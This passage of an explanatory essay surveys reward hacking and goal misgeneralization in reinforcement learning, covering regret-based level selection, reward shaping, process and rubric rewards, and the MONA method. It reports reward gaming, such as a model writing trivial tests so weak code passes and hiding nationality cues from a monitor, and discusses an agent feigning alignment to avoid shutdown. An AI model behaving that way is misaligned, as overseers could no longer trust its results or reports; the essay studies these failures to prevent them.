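| Maze | Best possible return | Return of a corner-seeking mouse | Regret |
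|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese far from the corner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax regret training uses an adversary, a program that searches for levels where the agent's regret is highest. The agent then trains on those levels to reduce its regret. For the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only mazes of the second kind, so the mouse's average loss would rise from about 0.001 to 1. An adversary that searched for low returns instead could fill the training with mazes of the third kind, where the mouse has nothing to learn.

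An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle follow the best policy in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If this method brings an agent within 0.001 of that minimum, the agent's average regret is at most 0.001 on any mix of levels, including a mix where the cheese is never in the corner. This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it weakens if the adversary fails to find the worst ones.

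In practice, the adversary keeps a store of levels and repeats three steps:

1. It draws new levels from the ordinary training mix and estimates the agent's regret on each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest regret.
3. The agent trains on stored levels, and the adversary updates its estimates.

Because levels are stored, the agent can train on a rare distinguishing level many times once the adversary has found it. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels to produce similar ones.

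Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary random sampling on three maze tasks. The cheese was usually in the corner in one task and on a dish in another. The third rewarded the mouse for opening chests, which required keys. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible, but the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests.

With random sampling, the agents pursued the proxy in the corner and chest tasks until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore doesn't hold for every task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret, which the experimenters calculated by solving each maze, worked best. It succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in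 100,000.

Designers of complicated tasks usually can't calculate the best possible return, but they can estimate it using the highest return that any attempt has achieved in the level. In the chest task, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than random sampling. Agents seldom earned much by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimated best return and the estimated regret were both too low there.

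The adversary also needs a way to reach distinguishing levels. If the training mix contains none, sampling cannot produce one. ACCEL still succeeded in this case when its random changes to levels could create distinguishing ones, for instance by moving the cheese, but the changes used in the main experiments could not.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, and acknowledge that this may not hold. This is a demanding assumption because designers are most likely to make mistakes in rare situations, as Alice did with lava, and a method that amplifies those situations also amplifies any reward errors in them. Suppose the reward identifies cheese by its colour and a few mazes contain a yellow sponge. A mouse that sensibly ignores the sponge has high measured regret in those mazes, so the adversary would select them and the mouse would learn to fetch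 sponges.

### How earlier goals affect later ones

When the training situations don't determine the goal, it would help to know which goal the agent's biases favour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second object. The training mazes contained no objects other than the goal, so a reward for reaching a red cross was equally consistent with seeking crosses, red things or any object.

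The agents then faced all 276 possible pairs from 24 objects, including some objects with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. Their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a rating for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and the ratings correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them.

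Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, but this is not a general rule. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Brown and Young also found that agents kept valuing features of their first goal after they had trained on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Their model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients, gives an object a value v equal to the sum of the values of its features. The probability that the agent goes to the object, when there is no other, is

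e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training on an object raises the values of its features until v reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4 and the agent learns about every feature equally fast.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, the red ring already has a value of 2 when its training begins, because the agent has learned to value red. This is 2 short of the target, so red and ring each gain 1. The agent finishes its training on rings but values crosses more than rings. In the full model, the agent can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another.

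Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 parameters to data from 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order matters less overall than the table suggests. The study used one type of network and one algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Its results still give designers good reason to consider an agent's whole training history, not only its last stage.

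*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related pattern in a language model. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning gave some indication of its frequency afterwards, but the developers predicted the changes more accurately when they also considered its advantage under the reward.

 The prediction uses the replicator equation from population genetics, in which a behaviour spreads at a rate that depends on how far its reward exceeds the average:

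growth rate of a behaviour's share = constant × (its reward − average reward)

The developers set the constant from a single run, and predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 runs then had a correlation of 0.79. The equation also makes precise the idea that biases decide which goal is learned. If two behaviours always earn the same reward, they grow at the same rate, so the one that was more common at the start stays more common by the same ratio.

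### Asking a mentor

Sometimes a designer has no training situation that distinguishes the intended goal from other goals. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to 2024 work by Trinh and others, in which an agent learns to detect unfamiliar situations and can then accept a penalty to ask an expert for the best action. The expert's answer supplies the evidence that training lacked when the goals call for different actions.

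The agent has to notice that moment. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when the models disagree. In CoinRun, a model that seeks coins and one that goes right would disagree as soon as the coin moved. But if every model has the same bias, they will all agree on running past the coin, and the agent won't defer. Shah and colleagues also warn that an agent that acts only when all its models agree may be too cautious to be useful. Whoever it defers to must also be reliable, as the example of the agent with the misguided partner shows.

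### Objections

Designers often don't know which correlations to break, as Starace argued. Shah and colleagues collect examples from image classifiers, including one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Another was meant to detect pneumonia but relied partly on which hospital had taken the X-ray. If designers miss such correlations in still pictures, they will surely miss some in the world, where many conditions stay the same throughout training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to arrange Alice's social life before a pandemic and concludes that she wants to meet people in restaurants rather than wherever she prefers.

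An agent can also create new situations as it becomes more skilful. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

Minimax regret partly answers this objection, since the adversary doesn't have to be given the proxy in advance. But someone still has to build a space of levels that includes the relevant variation, because an adversary that can only move walls and cheese can't create a situation like a pandemic.

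A more troubling case is an agent that pursues an unintended goal but behaves well in training because it expects people to shut it down otherwise. Shah and colleagues point out that such an agent would act exactly like one with the intended goal throughout training. More varied training situations would help only if the agent mistook one of them for deployment.

A possible drawback of variety, hypothesized in *Physics of RL*, is that more diverse reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to reason about how to get reward, instead of just behaving in ways that happen to get it. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 episodes. If they all take place in one environment, every episode can reinforce a habit that works only there. If they are spread over 100 environments, only about 100 episodes can reinforce each such habit, while all 10,000 can reinforce the strategy of working out what the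 grader rewards.

The hypothesis comes from a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more common. This framework could help researchers test arguments like this.

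The possible link between variety and reward-seeking is a serious objection, because varied situations can separate coins from walls but not reward-seeking from the intended goal. When the reward is correct, an agent that seeks reward and an agent that seeks the intended goal earn the same in every situation. When the reward is wrong, the two differ, but training favours the reward-seeker. But the intended goal is also a general strategy, so variety should help it against narrow habits too. Which of them benefits more from variety probably depends on how common each was at the start.

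The evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of training and taught them that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both studies compared models by how much reinforcement learning they had received, not by how varied their training was, so neither directly tests the hypothesis about variety.

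Starace's compression argument and the view that situations decide the goal both start from the problem that several goals fit all the evidence the agent received in training. In the room where all eight objects share one square, Starace would name the red key, and those who emphasise situations would move the objects apart. Either remedy works only if it rules out the goals the designer did not intend.

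## Whether denser rewards bring agents closer to the intended goal

Dense rewards can help an agent learn a task that it might otherwise never complete. Suppose a robot must make ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, and is rewarded only at the end. Choosing at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If every correct choice earned a reward, it would need about four tries to find each one, or forty in all. The evidence is much less favourable on whether the robot would also pursue the goal its designer had in mind.

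### Lucky successes

More detailed feedback can help an agent tell sound successes from lucky ones. An early study of this problem, *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019), describes an agent that answers questions by writing short programs that search a table. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its program returns the right answer. In one table of Olympic medals, the United States won the most silver medals and the most gold. A program that looked up the most gold therefore earned the same reward as the correct program when the question was who won the most silver.

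Agarwal and colleagues measured how much training on accidental successes hurts an agent's performance in small mazes with 14 deadly traps. The agent couldn't see the maze and had to follow directions such as "right, up, up, right". Some agents trained only on paths that followed the directions, while others also trained on paths that ignored them but still reached the goal. All the agents succeeded almost every time in the training mazes. In new mazes, the first group succeeded 92.6% of the time and the second 69.8%.

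Adding a learned reward that favoured some successful paths over others raised the second group's score to 74.5%. The method adjusted this reward until agents trained with it did better in a separate set of mazes. The agent still received the reward only once, at the end of a path, so the feedback was more detailed but no more frequent. The method also depended on lucky paths failing in the separate mazes. If those mazes had shared every quirk of the training mazes, as CoinRun levels do when the coin is always on the right, the method would have had no basis for favouring one kind of successful path over another.

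### A reward for progress that prevents arrival

The coin-seeking agent that shuttled between two squares got more reward from steps towards the coin than it would have from fetching it. The final reward needed to prevent this depends on the discount factor. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent moves along a corridor of four cells with the goal in the last one. It gets a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and a bonus for reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

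An agent in the cell next to the goal can step in and collect 1 plus the bonus. Or it can step back, step forward again, and repeat this forever. The first step forward comes one step later, the next comes three steps later, and so on, which is worth

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74

The agent will therefore never finish unless the bonus exceeds about 3.74. An agent with a higher discount factor needs a larger bonus. At 0.99, pacing back and forth is worth about 49.7, so the bonus has to exceed 48.7. A designer who tunes the bonus for one discount factor and then raises the factor may bring the problem back.

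Experiments have produced the same behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) uses this case to introduce a remedy that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999.

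### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. Each move then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Writing s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states it passes through, the return becomes

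[r₁ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₂ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[r₃ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The second bracket subtracts the γΦ(s₁) that the first one added, the third subtracts the γ²Φ(s₂) that the second one added, and so on down the line. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, after T steps this leaves

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

The last term disappears if the final state has a potential of zero, or if the episode never ends, the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

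In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal and the bonus be 2. An agent next to the goal then has these choices:

| Choice | Bonus only | Bonus plus 1 per step forward | Bonus plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step into the goal | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Pace back and forth forever | 0 | 4.74 | 1 |

With potential-based shaping, a step back gives a reward of −0.8 and the next step forward gives 1.1. Pacing back and forth still earns a little, but its discounted total over unlimited time is exactly 1. Shaping adds the same amount to finishing, so the advantage of finishing remains 2.

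*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in episodes of finite length, every final state needs a potential of zero. Suppose the corridor had a pit that ended the episode, and the designer gave the pit a potential of 3. The agent would earn an extra 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for falling in, and no later step would cancel it.

In potential-based reward shaping, a bad potential slows learning but doesn't change the best policy, even if the potential changes during training. Shaping that isn't equivalent to this form cannot guarantee the same best policy without assumptions about the task, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Modern training adds complications, such as learning from stored experience while the potential changes. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic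 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, regards the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would achieve from each state, although a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. With this potential, the best moves earn a shaped reward of zero on average and all other moves earn less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

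Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with particular estimates of how much each action is worth. Shaping is safe because it leaves the goal unchanged, but for the same reason it cannot correct a faulty reward or settle an ambiguous one. If "get the coin" and "go right" earn equal returns in every training level, they still earn equal returns after shaping with any potential. The initial estimates could affect which of the two the agent learns, but the theorem does not imply that they will favour the coin.

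A boat-racing game shows how strongly an agent's behavior depends on the underlying reward. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent played CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

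Krakovna and colleagues classify this as shaping that was not potential-based. In a potential-based version, the agent would lose as much reward when a target reappeared as it had gained by hitting it, so circling would gain it nothing. But OpenAI had used the game's own score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. Better shaping would have had no separate reward for finishing to preserve.

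### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

A designer might hope for a training reward that differs from the true one but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that improves on one can never get worse on the other.

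Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. Suppose the training reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this reward is unhackable, because the omitted room is never worth more than a room that counts. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two clean.

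Even the reward for two rooms fails once the robot can act at random. The training reward gives 0.6 to a robot that cleans only the attic, on six days out of ten, and 0 to one that cleans only the kitchen, every day. The owner values them at 0.6 and 1, and so prefers the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, if the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value.

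The proof is easiest to follow if the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose its policy. If two rewards never conflict, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives every score in between, so any third policy matches one mixture under the first reward and one mixture under the second. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the third policy under one reward and lower under the other, which would be a conflict. The two mixtures must be the same for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

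Considering only policies that are close to the best doesn't avoid the result. When there are finitely many policies, though, a useful unhackable reward nearly always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that part of the theorem.)

Partial credit in a dense reward either leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as potential-based shaping does, or creates some possibility of hacking. A sparse reward that leaves out something the designer cares about also creates that possibility.

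Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if their only conflict involves a policy the agent would never find, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change. A later definition by Laidlaw and others, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes, is more practical. Under this definition, a reward that correlates with the true one under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. By that standard, a dense reward can be imperfect and still worth using.

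### How experts write dense rewards

Potential-based shaping has been available since 1999, but designers often rely on trial and error. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function that way (Booth, Knox and colleagues, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023).

They then studied the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The sparse version gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry.

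Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 such reward functions with a standard learning algorithm. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reshuffled their ranking. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one function, the agent spent about 12,600 steps without hunger over all of training at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,300 at 0.8. Switching algorithms had similar effects. A dense reward may therefore speed up learning only in the set-up where its designer tuned it.

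Next, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to design the best agent they could. They could change the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and the ten best would receive a bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97% of participants shaped it.

Of the 30, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of food and water, the best policy for their reward was not the best policy for avoiding hunger. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

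Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. All 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Participants counted as overfitting if they had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold was fairly low, at four extra steps without hunger per episode, but some differences were much larger. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with one of those algorithms for another that scored 1,031.

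Invalid rewards arose mainly because participants misunderstood what a reward communicates. During the session, 83% of participants ranked the four conditions by how good they were and assigned numbers to match. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for being both. This person considered thirst worse than hunger, so gave 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty.

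That is a reasonable description of the agent's comfort, but the agent adds the rewards up. By standing at the water and drinking, it can earn 0.3 at nearly every step, or up to 60 in an episode, without risking the −1 it would get if it became thirsty on the way to the food. The best policy for this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. Most treated each reward as a grade for the current moment, as did the people whose praise taught the virtual dog to walk in circles.

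The study used a single simple task, and some of its experts had only taken a course in the subject. Professionals may do better, but they also specify far more complicated tasks, in which an invalid reward is harder to spot.

### Rewarding each step of a model's reasoning

Developers of language models usually choose between rewarding the final answer and rewarding each step of the reasoning. Rewarding only the answer again allows lucky successes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can guess the answer, invent a justification and score as well as one that worked it out.

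Developers can instead train a process reward model, a second model that grades the agent's steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates these rewards as harder to hack than outcome rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says they can work very well in mathematics, but warns that rewarding steps for looking plausible may teach a model "to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

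*ConsensusBench* (2026) argues that these graders change the objective, because a step can score well by resembling a reference solution even if it contributes nothing to the answer. In 2025, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 decided against learned step rewards because they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether it was correct. They also expected the model to exploit the grader, which they would then have to keep retraining.

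*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that language models trained on dense rewards often repeat early steps that are known to earn partial credit. In a mathematics task where a perfect answer earned 1, the experimenters told the grader to look for circular reasoning and deducted 0.3 when a model reasoned this way without reaching the exact answer.

Part of the problem is that training normally adds the step scores together. Suppose a sound solution has three steps that score 0.9 each, for a total of 2.7. A faulty one has a step that scores 0.2 but adds nine easy steps at 0.9 each, for a total of 8.3. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research that identifies this summing as a primary cause of reward hacking and instead judges a solution by its lowest future score. Under this rule, the sound solution would get 0.9 and the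 faulty one 0.2, so adding easy steps no longer helps. A model can still benefit from steps that the grader scores too highly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests using potential-based shaping, with the share of valid steps so far as the potential, and argues that the theorem makes process rewards a principled choice. The argument holds only if the designer applies the whole formula. Without discounting, the model must lose all its accumulated shaping reward when it finishes, so that only the correctness of the answer affects its total. The theorem doesn't cover a grader that rewards each good step and never takes the reward back.

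Another approach gets denser feedback from the outcome itself. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) train a language model to estimate, at each token of an attempt, the probability that the attempt will succeed. They also show the model other attempts at the same problem, and whether each succeeded, to make its estimates more accurate.

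Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5, falls to 0.2 after a mistake, rises to 0.9 after a correction and reaches 1 with the right answer. The changes are −0.3, +0.7 and +0.1, so training can discourage the mistake and encourage the correction. An outcome reward alone would give every token equal credit. The changes add up to 0.5, the difference between the final result and the first estimate, because the intermediate estimates cancel, as the potentials do in the corridor.

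Manvi and colleagues found that models improved faster when they learned from estimates of whether the checker would accept the answer. But training on these estimates doesn't do any more to favor correct answers over wrong ones that the checker accepts. *ConsensusBench* similarly splits the outcome into intermediate results that a program can check. This could expose some lucky guesses, since a model that guesses the answer may get the intermediate results wrong, but it helps only to the extent that the checks are correct.

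### Approval of each step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that frequent feedback doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. It compares two ways of training on identical step-by-step rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. The paper's method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits an action only with its own immediate reward, as if the discount factor were zero. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, so that the agent acts sensibly over longer periods.

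In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that trivial code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The myopic method produced lower measured reward but better code. The prompt told Gemini that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and Farquhar and colleagues believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

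In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data were constructed so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The myopic model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

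Both results occur because writing weak tests or a slanted summary increases reward only at the next step, and the myopic method gives the first step no credit for that later reward. The method would also fix the problem in the original corridor. An agent that considers only its next reward gets 1 or more for stepping forward and 0 for stepping back, so it walks straight to the goal.

It would not help the participant who ranked hunger and thirst, however. A hungry agent at the water gets 0.3 whether it stays or takes a first step towards the food, so it has no incentive to leave. Approval has to depend on where an action leads as well as on how good the current state is.

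That judgement must also come from the overseer, not from results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the slanted summaries reappeared. Even when approval comes from the overseer, the method doesn't stop single-step hacks, such as code that recognises the expected tests and prints the answers.

Its other drawback is that an agent learns only plans whose value its overseer can see. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts at the time, so rewarding approval would probably have discouraged it. That would be a real loss in Go, where winning is an exact specification of the goal. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but consider it probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

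## Whether scoring several criteria reduces reward hacking

One explanation of reward hacking is that a single score leaves out too much of what people want from an answer. Wang and colleagues develop this explanation in their April 2026 survey and call it the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People want answers to have many qualities, such as truthfulness, safety and relevance, and the right balance depends on the context. Training replaces these qualities with one score and then pushes the model towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. More capable models are better at finding such answers, and a grader that adapts alongside the model may still miss the same flaws.

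If this is right, designers should be able to reduce reward hacking by scoring each quality of an answer separately. For language models, they usually do this with a rubric.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Once the verifier, usually another language model, has marked each criterion as met or not, the reward is normally a weighted sum, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives as the general formula. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1:

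reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of pitfalls 0.9. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
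| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions fluids | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions light clothing | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 3.2 = 0.59 | 2.2 / 3.2 = 0.69 |

Answer B gets a higher reward even though it omits the most important advice. Advice on temperature and fluids together adds as many points as advice on urgent care, so the model can replace one with the other. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes the method as ordinary scalar reinforcement learning with a reward that has first been split into interpretable parts. Once the scores are added up, the reward cannot express the extra tasks that vector rewards can express in theory.

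Splitting the reward into several criteria still has advantages. A right-or-wrong reward has two levels, while five pass-or-fail criteria allow up to 32, so a model can get partial credit before it can write a perfect answer. Developers can also see which criteria an answer failed.

### The gains reported in 2025

Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of a small Qwen model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, larger models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. Training worked best when a judge saw the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, instead of judging each criterion separately and adding up the verdicts. Compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric, this method improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians,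 and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

Part of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a further test on HealthBench, a model trained on a judge's rating alone scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%. Giving it a rubric raised the score to 32.0% if the rubric was written without a reference answer, and to 35.9% if it was written from one. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in training and also scored the HealthBench results, which is a weakness that the multiple-choice results mostly avoid.

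Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, turned users' instructions into yes-or-no checklists. A judge scored each item from 0 to 100, and where possible a program checked items such as word counts. The model then learned to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average. This was the only method they compared that improved a Qwen model on all five benchmarks. It gained 6 points on InFoBench, which tests whether models follow detailed instructions.

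In early experiments, though, the models sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself. The lists had left out the obvious requirement that the answer address the request directly, so Viswanathan and colleagues added a universal criterion, with the maximum weight, that it should do so and suit the request's context.

### What happens to the things a list omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a theoretical reason to expect trouble from incomplete lists. They model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward mentions only some of them. The model assumes that:

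- more of any attribute is better for the person;
- resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means sacrificing another;
- the reward rises with every attribute it mentions, and never changes;
- the agent keeps going until its reward is as high as it can be.

They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's welfare falls below any given level. The conditions are that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

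Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and no attribute can fall below 0. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, maximizing it brings those two to about 7.1 each and the others to 0. The reward rises from 4 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 16 to 14.1. The total value may well rise before falling, since it would be 20 if all four attributes were at 5.

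If the reward also counts diversity, the three rewarded attributes end at about 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3, which is better than the start. But if well-being could fall to −10 without using any attention, the total would be only 7.3. Adding attributes to the reward therefore helps only if the attributes it still omits cannot fall very far.

The assumption that the agent optimises without limit is strong, since developers can stop training at any time. The assumption about resources fits language models better than it may seem to, because readers have limited attention and each sentence a model adds to satisfy a criterion makes the important advice harder to find.

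Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The agent could keep the attributes omitted from the reward at their original levels, which is difficult when nobody has listed them, or the person could revise the reward at regular intervals.

### Verifier errors and gaps in the rubric

A model trained on a rubric can go wrong because the verifier misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) using a panel of three stronger models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

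To find verifier errors, the study gave the panel the same answers and rubrics as the verifier. Every 25 training steps, it measured the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

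By the end of training with the weak verifier, the model was mostly learning to get credit it didn't deserve. These figures are conservative, because all three judges had to reject a criterion for it to count as an error. The errors fell into three groups of similar size: the verifier gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement, for implying something without stating it, or for making a related point instead of the right one. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, in similar proportions.

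To find gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training, both with and without seeing the rubric. After training with the strong verifier in medicine, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while those who didn't see it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

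This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being verifiably correct or avoiding something undesirable. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not rebalance the rubrics and train again. They also ran each configuration only once, and the panel consisted of models, whose judgments may differ from those of patients or doctors.

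A better verifier still helped, cutting the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even a perfect verifier can only check the criteria it is given.

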